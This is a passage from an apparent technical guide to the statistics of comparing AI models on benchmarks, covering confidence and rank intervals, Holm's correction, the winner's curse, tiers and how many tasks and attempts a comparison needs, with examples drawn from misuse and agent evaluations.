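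Many of the ten differences could be due to chance, since five are gaps of a single success. The password result is not due to chance: when Jain and colleagues repeated that scenario with 60 new battles per defender, attacks succeeded in 30 against Opus and 6 against GPT-5.4. Two models with similar totals can therefore differ by a large and repeatable margin on one kind of task.

The published counts also allow a paired interval that treats the scenarios as a sample. The average gap is 1.6 points and its standard error is 3.6. With only 21 scenarios, the multiplier should be 2.09 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 7.5 points and the interval runs from −5.9 to 9.1. Treating all 630 battles as independent would give a margin of only 4.4 points. The password scenario accounts for about half of the variance in the scenario gaps.

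Error bars don't account for the choice of scoring rule. Under a broader rule that counted protected text anywhere in the defender's output, attacks succeeded 48 times against Opus and 34 times against GPT-5.4, reversing the order of the two models.

### Finding no gap and showing that there is none

A p-value of 0.57 doesn't show that the two defenders are equally resistant, because a test with only three battles per model would almost certainly find no significant difference either. To show that two models are practically equal, the evaluator has to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest gap that would not matter, and then show that the true gap is smaller.

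The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. With a 5% error rate for each, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The 90% interval uses 1.645 standard errors instead of the 1.96 used for a 95% interval.

The 90% interval for A's lead over B on new tasks runs from −6.8 to 10.8 points. It includes zero, so the evaluator can't claim that A is better. It also extends beyond the equivalence margin of 5 points on both sides, so the evaluator can't claim that the two are equivalent. On the same 70 tasks, the interval runs from −1.0 to just over 5.0 points, which narrowly misses equivalence within 5 points but shows it within 6. For the two defenders in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the 90% interval is −4.6 to 7.8 points, which is wide for models that attackers beat less than 10% of the time.

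A gap can also be clearly different from zero but too small to matter. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares prompts with and without worked examples, using seven models on two datasets. Thirteen of the 14 intervals for the effect include zero, and the paper states that they "do not establish equivalence between prompts". The exception is gpt-oss-20b on one dataset, where the examples lowered the score by 0.011 percentage points, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.017. An effect that small would fall inside almost any equivalence margin.

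People easily mistake "no clear difference" for "no difference", and Miller arguably does so in an invented example. A model called Dreadnought beats its rival Galleon on two of three tests, but the only statistically clear result is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reject the view that Dreadnought is better overall, and lean the opposite way. But the intervals for the other two tests allow Dreadnought leads of up to 7.2 and 6.1 points, so the data give little reason to think Galleon is better overall.

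To assess the marginal risk of a new open-weight model, an evaluator only has to show that it isn't stronger than the best earlier model by more than a set amount, since nobody worries that it might be weaker. Medical researchers use the same kind of one-sided test, called a *non-inferiority* test, to check that a new treatment isn't worse than an old one by more than a limit. The methoxyflurane study set its limit in advance, at a risk ratio of 1.05.

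If B was the strongest open-weight model before A, a developer who wanted to release A could truthfully say that the test found no significant increase in capability, even though the upper limit for A's lead on new tasks is 10.8 points. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant increase. Under a non-inferiority rule with a limit of 5 points, A would fail on the same data, and the developer would have to run a larger test to show that A's lead is below that limit.

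## Turning scores into ranks

An evaluator who publishes six scores, each with its margin of error, makes six separate statements, and an error in one doesn't make the others wrong. A ranking of six models is one of 720 possible orders, and it is correct only if all fifteen pairs are in the right order. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and 173 models form 14,878.

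The more pairs an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that at least one gap will look real by chance. If models A to F were all equally good, each gap would exceed its 95% margin in only 5% of tests, but at least one of the fifteen gaps would do so in about 37%. That figure would be 54% if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in five of them. On the 70 tested tasks, ten of the fifteen gaps exceed their margins. The evaluator has to allow for having made fifteen comparisons before turning those results into ranks.

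### Rank intervals from paired tests

A *rank interval* is the range of positions that the data leave open for a model at a stated confidence. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build it in three steps:

1. Compare the model with each rival on the same tasks, and compute one p-value for "the rival is better" and one for "the rival is worse".
2. Correct these p-values for the number of comparisons, and keep only the results that survive.
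3. Count. The model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of rivals that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the number of models minus the number of rivals that are clearly worse.

The second step uses *Holm's correction*, which the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *K* tests and a total error rate α, the smallest must be at or below α/*K*, the next at or below α/(*K* − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the procedure stops, and that comparison and all later ones count as unresolved. The older Bonferroni correction holds every p-value to α/*K*, so it never resolves a comparison that Holm's leaves unresolved. Both corrections remain valid however strongly the tests depend on one another, which matters here because all the models attempt the same tasks.

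On the 70 tested tasks, the gap between model D and each rival has a standard error of 1.85 points. A 95% interval for D's rank allows a 2.5% error rate at each end. The five tests for better rivals share the 2.5% at one end, and the five tests for worse rivals share the 2.5% at the other.

| Claim | Gap | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than D | 6.0 points | 0.0006 | 0.025 / 5 = 0.0050 | established |
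| B is better than D | 4.0 points | 0.015 | 0.025 / 4 = 0.0063 | unresolved, stop |
| F is worse than D | 6.3 points | 0.0003 | 0.025 / 5 = 0.0050 | established |
| E is worse than D | 3.1 points | 0.045 | 0.025 / 4 = 0.0063 | unresolved, stop |

One rival is clearly better, so D ranks second at best. One is clearly worse, so D ranks fifth at worst (6 − 1). The same count for every model gives:

| Model | Success rate | Rank interval, same 70 tasks | Rank interval, new tasks |
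|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| B | 48.0% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| C | 46.0% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| D | 44.0% | 2 to 5 | 1 to 6 |
| E | 40.9% | 4 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| F | 37.7% | 5 to 6 | 1 to 6 |

On the tested tasks, eight of the fifteen pairs of models differ by more than the corrected margin. Two other pairs, A–C and B–D, are each 4 points apart, which exceeds only the uncorrected margin. No model has a settled rank, and A, B and C could each be first.

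For new tasks, the standard error of a gap rises to 5.3 points. A's lead of 12.3 points over F, the largest on the leaderboard, has a p-value of about 0.01, above the first threshold of 0.005. A would have needed a lead of 13.8 points to meet that threshold. The test therefore doesn't distinguish any two models, and every model could hold any rank.

Each interval in the table has 95% confidence for a model the reader chose before seeing the results. This is called *marginal* coverage, and it isn't guaranteed for a reader who looks up whichever model came first. That reader needs *simultaneous* coverage, a 95% chance that all six intervals are right at once. Neuhof and Benjamini get it by running Holm's correction once over all 30 one-sided tests, with a total error rate of 5%. C's lead over E then narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.0027 against a threshold of 0.0022. C's interval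 widens to 1 to 5 and E's to 3 to 6, while the other four stay the same.

### The same scores with different units

The two columns of rank intervals differ only in what the evaluator imagines repeating. Neuhof and Benjamini show how much this matters on MMLU, using published results for 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 prompt variants (different wordings of the instructions). They sampled 100 questions per subject, for a total of 570,000 responses per model. Throughout their main analysis, they keep the average scores the same and change only the *unit*, which is what counts as a fresh draw in the test.

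The models are clearly distinguishable when each response is treated as a unit, but this counts 100 wordings of one question as 100 separate pieces of evidence. The ranking remains clear when prompt variants are the units, even if only 57 of the 100 variants are used. When the 57 subjects are the units, the intervals widen and overlap, and three models could rank fourth. The order therefore depends much more on which subjects are in the test than on how the questions are worded.

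They also ranked the models within single subjects, using questions as the units of analysis. The models formed several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were indistinguishable in virology, the subject closest to a misuse test. Each model had given 10,000 virology answers, but to only 100 questions. Virology was one of 27 subjects in which at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three.

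One remedy is to drop the subjects that don't separate the models. Choosing those subjects with the same data used to rank the models would bias the ranking, so Neuhof and Benjamini allocate 30% of the permitted error to the choice and 70% to ranking the models on the remaining subjects. This is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but it doesn't help an institute that wants to know which model is best at virology, because the filter removes that subject.

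A precise rank can also rest on a difference too small to matter. Some mid-table models had only one possible rank each, even though their scores were very close, because tests on 570,000 units can detect tiny gaps. When the tests had to establish a lead of more than 2 points, their rank intervals overlapped under every choice of unit.

### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the model's true performance, because chance usually contributes to a first-place score, along with ability. This effect is known as the *winner's curse*. The bias comes from picking a model because its score is the highest, so it does not affect the score of a model chosen in advance.

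Suppose again that A to F are equally good. Their scores then differ only because some models suit the tasks better and some are luckier in their attempts. These two effects have a combined variance of 0.00143, or a standard deviation of 3.8 points. This variance is the error term in the generalizability coefficient.

The highest of six draws from a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the center. If the six models were equally good, the top score would therefore overstate its model's generalized accuracy by 1.27 × 3.8 = 4.8 points on average. Task difficulty adds no bias, since it is as likely to raise all six scores as to lower them. Model A scored 5.6 points above the average of the six, only slightly more than the 4.8 points expected from equally good models.

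The top score's error grows as more models are added. With 20 equally capable models, the top score would overstate its model's ability by about 7.1 points, and the bottom score would understate its model's ability by the same amount.

The winner's curse can distort assessments of misuse risk in two directions. An institute that compares the top score with a danger threshold may conclude too early that an open-weight model has crossed it. If the institute instead compares a new release with the published score of the earlier leader, the baseline is too high and the new model seems to add less risk than it does. Running both models on new tasks avoids the second error.

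A simple correction called *shrinkage* pulls every score toward the average. The generalizability coefficient implies that about 32% of the variance in the six scores reflects true differences, so A keeps 32% of its 5.6-point lead over the average and ends up at 46.2%. But the right correction depends on how much models of this kind truly differ, and six models are too few to estimate this well. A's score would be 5.6 points too high if the true spread were zero, but only about 0.7 points too high if it were 10 points, the top of the range consistent with the data.

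### Estimating the overstatement by resampling

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement without assuming any particular distribution of abilities. Their method is a form of *bootstrap*, which imitates a repeat of the test by drawing from the tasks already in hand:

1. Draw *m* of the *N* tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each drawn task together. They set *m* to *N* to the power 0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 tasks and 45 for 70.
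2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks. Record how far the winner's score there exceeds the same model's score on the full set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess. Multiply it by √(*m*/*N*), since scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the top score.

The same steps give an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. The draws also show how often each model lands in each position.

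An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the test contains. It handles ties badly because small accidental gaps between equal models carry over into the draws and look real. In the simulations of *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), intervals from an ordinary bootstrap covered the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for intervals built from paired tests and Holm's correction. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise that outweighs the accidental gaps, so equal models change places from draw to draw, but drawing too few also hides real gaps.

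The method assumes a fixed set of models, scores between 0 and 1, and tasks that are independent draws from one population. The models' results on a task may be correlated in any way. The proof that the method removes most of the bias also makes the stronger assumption that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization and rely on two checks to show that the method works on realistic data.

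For the first check, they randomly split the tasks in each of 14 public benchmarks in half, 200 times. They used one half to pick the winner and the other to rescore it. The size of the winner's average error on each benchmark, ignoring its sign, averaged 2.38 points across the benchmarks before the correction and 0.73 after it. For the second check, they simulated 100 leaderboards in which the models' true abilities were known. These were modeled on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software bugs and other issues from real projects. The correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

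These are averages, and any single corrected score can still be far from the true value. In the simulation, the winner's typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because subtracting an average bias doesn't remove the random error. The correction can also subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead. With two models at 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the winner's true bias is less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts 0.18.

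The correction left the largest errors on small benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, the split-half error fell from 7.8 to 3.2 points. The airline part of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, also has 50 tasks, and there the correction turned an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6. An evaluator with 70 tasks can use the method to show that the top score is probably inflated, but shouldn't treat the corrected score as precise.

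SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each a model with its agent software. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%, and the method lowers both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A record set by half a point is therefore weak evidence of progress. The small rises don't prove that the seven new leaders were no better than the old ones, since the correction applies to one winner's score and doesn't test the gap between two models.

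The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across all 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point on seven. The largest was on the LiveBench part with 50 tasks.

### How tiers can mislead

Many evaluators would rather publish a few *tiers*, groups of models of similar standing, than a range of ranks for each model. Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard and add each model to the current tier as long as the rank intervals of all its models share at least one position. A model that would break this rule starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries fall into the leading tier, because sixth place lies within all 13 intervals. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier.

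The size of a tier depends on the percentage of draws that each interval covers. The tier has 13 entries when the intervals contain the middle 80% of each entry's positions in the draws, 24 at 95%, and 29 at 99%. These percentages describe the draws, and the method's formal guarantee for tiers holds only as the number of tasks grows without limit.

Paired tests may separate models that share a tier. Applied to the intervals for the 70 tested tasks, the rule puts A, B, C and D in the first tier, because all four could be second or third. E and F form the second tier. But the paired tests show that A is clearly better than D on these tasks, and they don't separate D from E, which are in different tiers. Under the simultaneous intervals, E joins the first tier, because all five models could now be third. A and E would then share a tier even though the paired tests clearly established a 9-point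 gap between them.

The same eight results can produce two tiers or three, depending on how tiers are defined. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, assign each model a tier by the longest chain of established wins above it. A model with no established loss is in tier 1, a model whose established losses are all to tier-1 models is in tier 2, and so on. By this rule, A, B and C are in tier 1, D and E are in tier 2, and F is in tier 3, because A beats D and D beats F.

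If all the established wins are correct, the chain rule guarantees only that a model's true rank is no better than its tier number, so a model in tier 3 ranks third or lower. It doesn't imply that every model in tier 1 is better than every model in tier 2, and the tests don't separate C from D. Khosravi and Huo also warn that tier 1 includes any model for which no comparison has been settled, so a weak model with too little data would appear among the leaders. A security team that wants to know whether D is as good as A should look up the comparison between those two models, regardless of their tiers.

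### Ranks on a new kind of task

A model's average rank can hide large differences between subjects. The hierarchical method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* therefore predicts a model's rank on a subject that wasn't in the test. For each model, the evaluator builds a rank interval within each subject, then bases the prediction on one of the lowest lower ends and one of the highest upper ends of those intervals.

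Neuhof and Benjamini call the result a prediction interval because it is meant to contain the model's true rank on a new subject. If the subjects are independent draws from one population, it does so with a probability of 1 minus two error rates, one for the intervals within subjects and one for the choice of the prediction interval's ends. Their examples set these rates to 5% and 50%, so the guarantee is only 45%. More data doesn't necessarily narrow the interval, because it has to be wide if the models' true ranks change from subject to subject.

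The method needs many subjects. The second error rate must be at least 2/(*n* + 1) for *n* subjects, which is 40% for the four strata of the invented leaderboard. Adding 5% for the first error rate leaves a guarantee of at most 55%, and a 90% guarantee would take 39 subjects. The strata also violate the main assumption, that subjects are drawn at random, because the evaluator chose the four levels of difficulty. The method would suit a biology test with dozens of subjects much better.

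An evaluator who cares about one known subject can rank the models on that subject alone. Moondra and colleagues recommend a small set of rankings for the Arena votes. They count a vote as covered if a ranking gave its winner a high enough probability. Five rankings together covered more than 96% of the votes, while the single global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. Coverage measures how well the rankings fit these votes, but it doesn't limit how often a model's position is wrong.

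On a small leaderboard, ranking models separately in each stratum means more comparisons with less data for each. Four strata give 60 pairs instead of 15, and the hardest stratum has only eight tasks. In the earlier weighting example, B succeeded in five of 40 attempts on those tasks and A in none. Even if all the attempts were independent, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.055 for that difference before any correction for multiple comparisons. Scores for each stratum are worth publishing, but ranks based on eight tasks would mostly reflect chance.

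### Ranks while the results come in

Evaluators often check the standings during a test and stop when the order looks clear. Holm's correction accounts for the number of pairs compared but not the number of checks. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked their ranks 200 times during each run. At a nominal error rate of 5%, at least one interval was wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the paired test. With a single planned check, the rate was below 4%.

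An alternative method measures evidence by an imaginary gambler's winnings. For each ordered pair, say A over F, the gambler starts with one unit of money and, on every question, bets a fixed share of the current total that A will outscore F. If A is no better than F, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every question without inflating the error rate.

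The method starts with a list of every possible order of the models, including ties (4,683 orders for six models). It removes an order once the gamblers who bet against it hold 20 units on average, and it reports a rank statement only if it is true in every remaining order. With at least 95% probability, all of these statements are correct at all times, whatever rule the evaluator uses to decide when to stop. In the simulation with six equal models, the method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

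This requires a fixed set of models and a random order of questions, and every model must answer every question until the evaluator permanently drops it. On large tests the method can save a lot of computation. Khosravi and Huo used it on stored MMLU results for 395 models and identified the top three using 6.2% of the full set of evaluations. It saves less on a small test. Over 70 tasks, a gambler who backed A against F would typically finish with fewer than ten units, but a simple version of the method that corrects each pair separately requires 600. An evaluator who has already planned a fixed test of this size should analyse the results once, at the end.

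### The case for plain ranks

Readers understand a plain rank such as "A came first" at once, while a range of "1 to 6" for every model looks like a refusal to answer. Plain ranks also have a statistical justification when only performance on the benchmark matters, not performance on new tasks, as with a danger level set on one named test. For this case, Khosravi and Huo offer a version of their method that defines ability as a model's average over the whole benchmark, so nothing remains to estimate once every model has answered every question.

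That argument works for recorded results, but a language model would produce different results on the next run. Although A had the most successes in the 350 recorded attempts, B or C could still have a higher expected success rate on those 70 tasks.

For some decisions, ranking the models by score alone is enough. A security team that must pick one model and has no other basis for choosing should pick A. No other model has a better estimate, and if all six are equally good, the team loses nothing by picking A. But if C is cheaper to run, the rank intervals become useful because they show that the case for paying more for A is weak.

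The order is a worse guide for an institute that can afford to fine-tune only two models. It would lead the institute to choose A and B, although C could actually be the best and D the second best, even on the tested tasks. The order can also mislead readers about marginal risk, because "a new model has taken first place" sounds like an increase in capability, which A's lead over B does not establish.

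Arena already prints a range of ranks, which it calls a rank spread, beside each position, and this also weakens the objection about simplicity. When Neuhof and Benjamini recomputed the ranges for 45 models with Holm's correction, about half stayed the same and the rest became wider. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model in fifth place, kept its range of 2 to 8. The range was that wide even though every model in the analysis had been in more than 2,000 comparisons.

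A rank interval doesn't show the size of the gaps between scores. Neighbours in a ranking can be a tenth of a point apart or ten points apart. The evaluator can show these gaps by sorting the table by score, printing each score with its margin, and giving the rank interval in place of the position number.

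## How many tasks and attempts a comparison needs

Every model on the invented leaderboard could hold any rank on new tasks. The evaluator could have predicted this before running the test, because the error in the gap between two models' scores depends on the size of the test and on variance components that a small trial can estimate.

### The smallest gap a test can find

The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true gap between two models that a test of a given size would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. A gap counts as detected if the observed gap exceeds its 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall below the margin half the time. The true gap therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center.

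For new tasks, the standard error of a paired difference comes from the model-by-task interaction and from chance in the attempts. With *n* tasks and *R* attempts per model at each task, the minimum detectable difference is

2.8 × √( 2 × ( *V*(interaction) + *V*(attempts) / *R* ) / *n* ).

Miller derives a more general version, in which the two models can differ in how random they are and in how many attempts they get. With the leaderboard's components, 0.088 and 0.06, the formula gives 2.8 × √(2 × 0.100 / 70), or 15 points. Models A to F span only 12.3. Other designs do better or worse:

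| Tasks | Attempts per task | Attempts per model | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 70 | 18.2 points |
| 70 | 5 | 350 | 15.0 points |
| 70 | 10 | 700 | 14.5 points |
| 140 | 5 | 700 | 10.6 points |
| 350 | 1 | 350 | 8.1 points |
| 630 | 5 | 3,150 | 5.0 points |
| 930 | 1 | 930 | 5.0 points |

Doubling the attempts at each task lowers the smallest detectable gap between models by half a point, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it by more than four. With 70 tasks, the smallest detectable gap would be 14 points even with unlimited attempts.

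A test that is too small also overstates the gaps it detects. If A were 5 points better than B, the 70-task test would detect the gap only about 15% of the time. When it did, the observed gap would be at least 10.5 points, because smaller gaps fall within the margin.

A full ranking needs even more tasks. If a gap must remain significant after a correction for fifteen pairs, the first threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.94 standard errors, and the number of tasks needed rises from 630 to about 1,140. According to Xu and colleagues, limiting the winner's curse so that the top score is overstated by less than ε points on average takes (δ/ε)² tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25.1, so a limit of 1 point takes about 630 tasks.

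Testing agents on this many tasks and attempts is expensive. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the costs of published runs and found a median of $3.26 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, with costs ranging from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and its software. At the median price, finding a 5-point gap would cost about $10,000 per model with five attempts per task and $3,000 with one.

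### Why new tasks beat repeated attempts

Suppose the evaluator can afford *T* attempts per model in total. The variance of the gap is then

2 × ( *R* × *V*(interaction) + *V*(attempts) ) / *T*.

Raising *R* increases the first term and does not change the second. One attempt per task therefore gives the smallest error whatever the values of the components, as long as adding tasks requires no extra resources.

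How much an evaluator loses by repeating questions instead of adding new ones depends on the variance components. In Miller's worked example, the variance from chance is three times the interaction variance, whereas on the invented leaderboard it is only two thirds of the interaction variance. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers Miller's detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but spreading the same number of answers over 1,980 questions would lower it to 4.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources of variance prediction noise and data noise. It finds that paired comparison gains the most power when prediction noise is the larger, and can then reveal differences several times smaller.

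Messing tested this trade-off on MMLU, where the answer key gives the right score. One strategy asked each question three times. The other started with a pilot of 30 questions, estimated the variance components, and used the remaining calls wherever they would reduce the error most. It added new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then new prompt wordings. The first strategy produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the second at every budget.

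Tasks do cost something, of course. If writing one more task costs *c* times as much as one round of attempts at it by all the models, the best number of attempts per task is

*R* = √( *c* × *V*(attempts) / *V*(interaction) ).

For the leaderboard's components, this gives about three attempts if a task costs ten times as much as a round, and about eight if it costs a hundred times as much. Five attempts is the right number when a task costs about 37 times as much as a round. The invented leaderboard's design is therefore defensible if its tasks were expensive, though it still can't distinguish between the models.

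### When repeated attempts are worth buying

The case against repetition assumes that the evaluator wants to compare average success on new tasks. If the claim covers only the tested tasks, the interaction no longer counts as error, and only more attempts can make the comparison more precise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs nine full runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% probability, and 15 runs for 95%. One pass over the leaderboard's 70 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so detecting a true 2-point lead of A over B with 80% probability would take 34 attempts per task, compared with the five the leaderboard used.

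Few comparisons come close to that many tasks and attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examines coding agents built on open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. With three runs each, the weaker of two agents on the same model came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible samples of runs. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

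Some questions require repeated attempts at the same task. An evaluator who wants to estimate the chance of at least one success in ten tries needs at least ten attempts per task. Measuring reliability also takes many attempts. Even ten successes in ten runs on *WingBench* (2026), a test of agents that search for better wing designs, would leave a 95% interval for the success rate of about 69% to 100%.

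Detecting rare successes takes even more attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, five attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and it takes about 150 to raise that chance to 95%. This matters mainly in the hardest stratum, where a first success may change a decision about a danger level. It would be sensible to make a hundred extra attempts there and only one on each easy task, provided the evaluator reports the extra attempts separately.

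Finally, separating chance from the interaction requires repeating some tasks, but a few dozen are enough. The model has to generate a fresh answer each time. In the experiments behind *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that ran the models initially returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of repeated calls, which would have made the models look perfectly consistent if no one had noticed.

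### Getting more from scarce tasks

An institute that tests models on hacking or virology can rarely get 900 tasks, because experts have to write and check them and the tasks have to stay secret. If a model has trained on the tasks, its score no longer measures the same thing. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation program that hides its datasets from model developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy is easier with open-weight models because the evaluator can run them on its own machines, but it still prevents institutes from pooling their tasks in public.

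Writing several variants of one task takes less work than inventing new tasks, but each variant adds less information. Suppose 350 tasks consist of 70 programs with five different flaws each, and the differences between two models have a correlation of 0.3 within a program. With one attempt at each task, the smallest detectable gap would be about 12 points, compared with 8 points for 350 unrelated tasks and 15 points for 70 tasks with five attempts each.

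The evaluator can also choose how to divide the tasks among strata. The standard rule is *Neyman allocation*, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as assigning samples to each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For comparing models, this should be the standard deviation of the paired differences, which can be roughly approximated by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the stratum's success rate. With this approximation, the rule changes the leaderboard's allocation from 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks to 18, 30, 18 and 4. This is a poor choice for a misuse test because it lowers the variance by only 4% and halves the number of tasks in the hardest stratum.

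Allocation helps more when the weights differ from the task counts. Under the weights that favored hard tasks (10%, 20%, 30% and 40%), the rule assigns 8, 20, 24 and 18 tasks, and the variance falls by about 22%. Published gains are also modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that in a test on a version of MMLU, equal or proportional allocation left about 91% of the squared error of plain random sampling. Allocation by estimated variability left about 84%, which is equivalent to using roughly a fifth more questions with plain random sampling.

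Jo and Wilson apply the same rule to attempts: ask every question a few times, then spend the rest of the budget on questions whose results varied. This suits a claim about the tested tasks, since most model-task pairs on the leaderboard gave the same result on all five attempts. But a task with five failures has an estimated variability of zero, so it gets no further attempts, even if the sixth would have succeeded. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on human audits of model outputs, avoids such zeros by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot count. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can also make the rule less efficient than giving every question the same number of attempts.

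A more drastic option is to drop tasks that don't separate the models. A task gives the most information about ability when the chance of success is 50%, and half as much at about 15% or 85%. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30 to 70% of attempts, which removed 44 to 70% of the tasks across a set of agent benchmarks. The agents' order stayed mostly the same. In the hardest check, on agent software that wasn't used in the selection, the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

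For six similar models, 90% still allows one or two wrong pairs out of fifteen, and the mistakes presumably fall on the close pairs that a leaderboard is supposed to rank. The filter also predicted absolute scores poorly, so it isn't suited to comparing a model's score with a danger level.

Dropping such tasks saves money only if the evaluator does it before running them. Suppose models A and B get identical results on half of the 70 tasks. Leaving those out afterwards doubles the gap between the models but also roughly doubles the standard error, so the evidence for a difference is no stronger. Selecting tasks based on the same results can also bias the comparison. An evaluator who keeps the tasks on which the higher-scoring models did better will keep those where the leader was lucky, which inflates its lead. Ndzomga avoided this by selecting tasks without using the tested agent's results.

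Questions carefully selected to separate models still tend to rank them in different orders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* screened questions for how strongly they separated a few systems, using a judge that took no part in the later scoring. The screened set had about ten times as much variance between systems as MT-Bench, a public set of questions for chat models, but the interaction between systems and questions was also about two thirds larger.

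Stopping early can save tasks too. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished benchmarks in random order to find when a partial run gave the same verdict on a pair as the full run. A partial run was sufficient if at most 5% of verdicts were wrong in either direction, at most 5% were reached before every task group had its share, and at most 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved. AppWorld, where agents operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and the smaller SWE-bench Lite was still insufficient at 95%, mainly because too many pairs remained unresolved.

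The replays show how soon a partial run agrees with the full benchmark, but the full benchmark may itself be too small to identify the better model. An evaluator who stops a live test early also needs one of the methods that stay valid when results are checked repeatedly. A hierarchical model can make estimates for small strata more stable, but if the hardest stratum is missing tasks, the model can fill that gap only with a guess based on the easier ones.

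### Error that more tasks cannot remove

A program can check whether an agent recovered the right flag. Free-text answers, such as advice on a failed virology experiment, need a grader, and evaluators often use another language model as the *judge*. A judge may consistently give higher scores to one model's style, and adding more questions does not reduce that bias.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* measured this with 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient, the share of score variance that reflects true differences, can never exceed

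*V*(models) / ( *V*(models) + *V*(model-by-judge interaction) ),

because the number of questions doesn't divide the last term. With all nine judges as the reference group, this ceiling ranged from 0.600 on MT-Bench to 0.792. But that group included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With the six current judges, the ceilings rose to between 0.798 and 0.929, so only MT-Bench stayed below the conventional target of 0.8. There, no number of questions would be enough for a single judge, while five judges would reach the target with 30 questions.

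The size of the problem thus depends heavily on the judges, and also on their task. MT-Bench's own instructions, with a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, raised its ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. When judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.986, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. The pairwise method introduced a different error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. On the invented leaderboard, that would be larger than A's lead over D. The evaluator should therefore run every pair in both orders.

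The same paper gives minimum detectable differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale for one judge and the usual number of questions. These figures are the standard error multiplied by 1.96, without the additional 0.84 needed for 80% power, so a test would detect gaps of that size only half the time. At 80% power, the range is about 0.59 to 1.77 points.

Suppose a single judge's preferences shift each leaderboard score by a typical 2 points. Even with unlimited tasks, the detectable gap would be 2.8 × √(2 × 0.02²), or about 8 points. Averaging four independent judges would halve that gap. Judges also mattered in Messing's study of a safety benchmark, where differences between three of them made up 43.8% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions cost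 120 times as much as the original and cut the error by only another 5%.

### Planning the test

An evaluator can put these calculations to work in five steps.

1. Run a pilot. Twenty tasks from all strata, with every model making three attempts at each, is a reasonable start. In one of Messing's applications, a small pilot gave the same broad guidance on design as a run eight times its size.

2. Estimate the components and allow for their error. With six models and 20 tasks, the 95% interval for the variance of a gap runs from about 0.77 to 1.36 times the estimate. A calculated need for 630 tasks could really mean anything from 480 to 850. With only two models in the pilot, the range would be 360 to 1,340, so it is safer to plan for the upper part.

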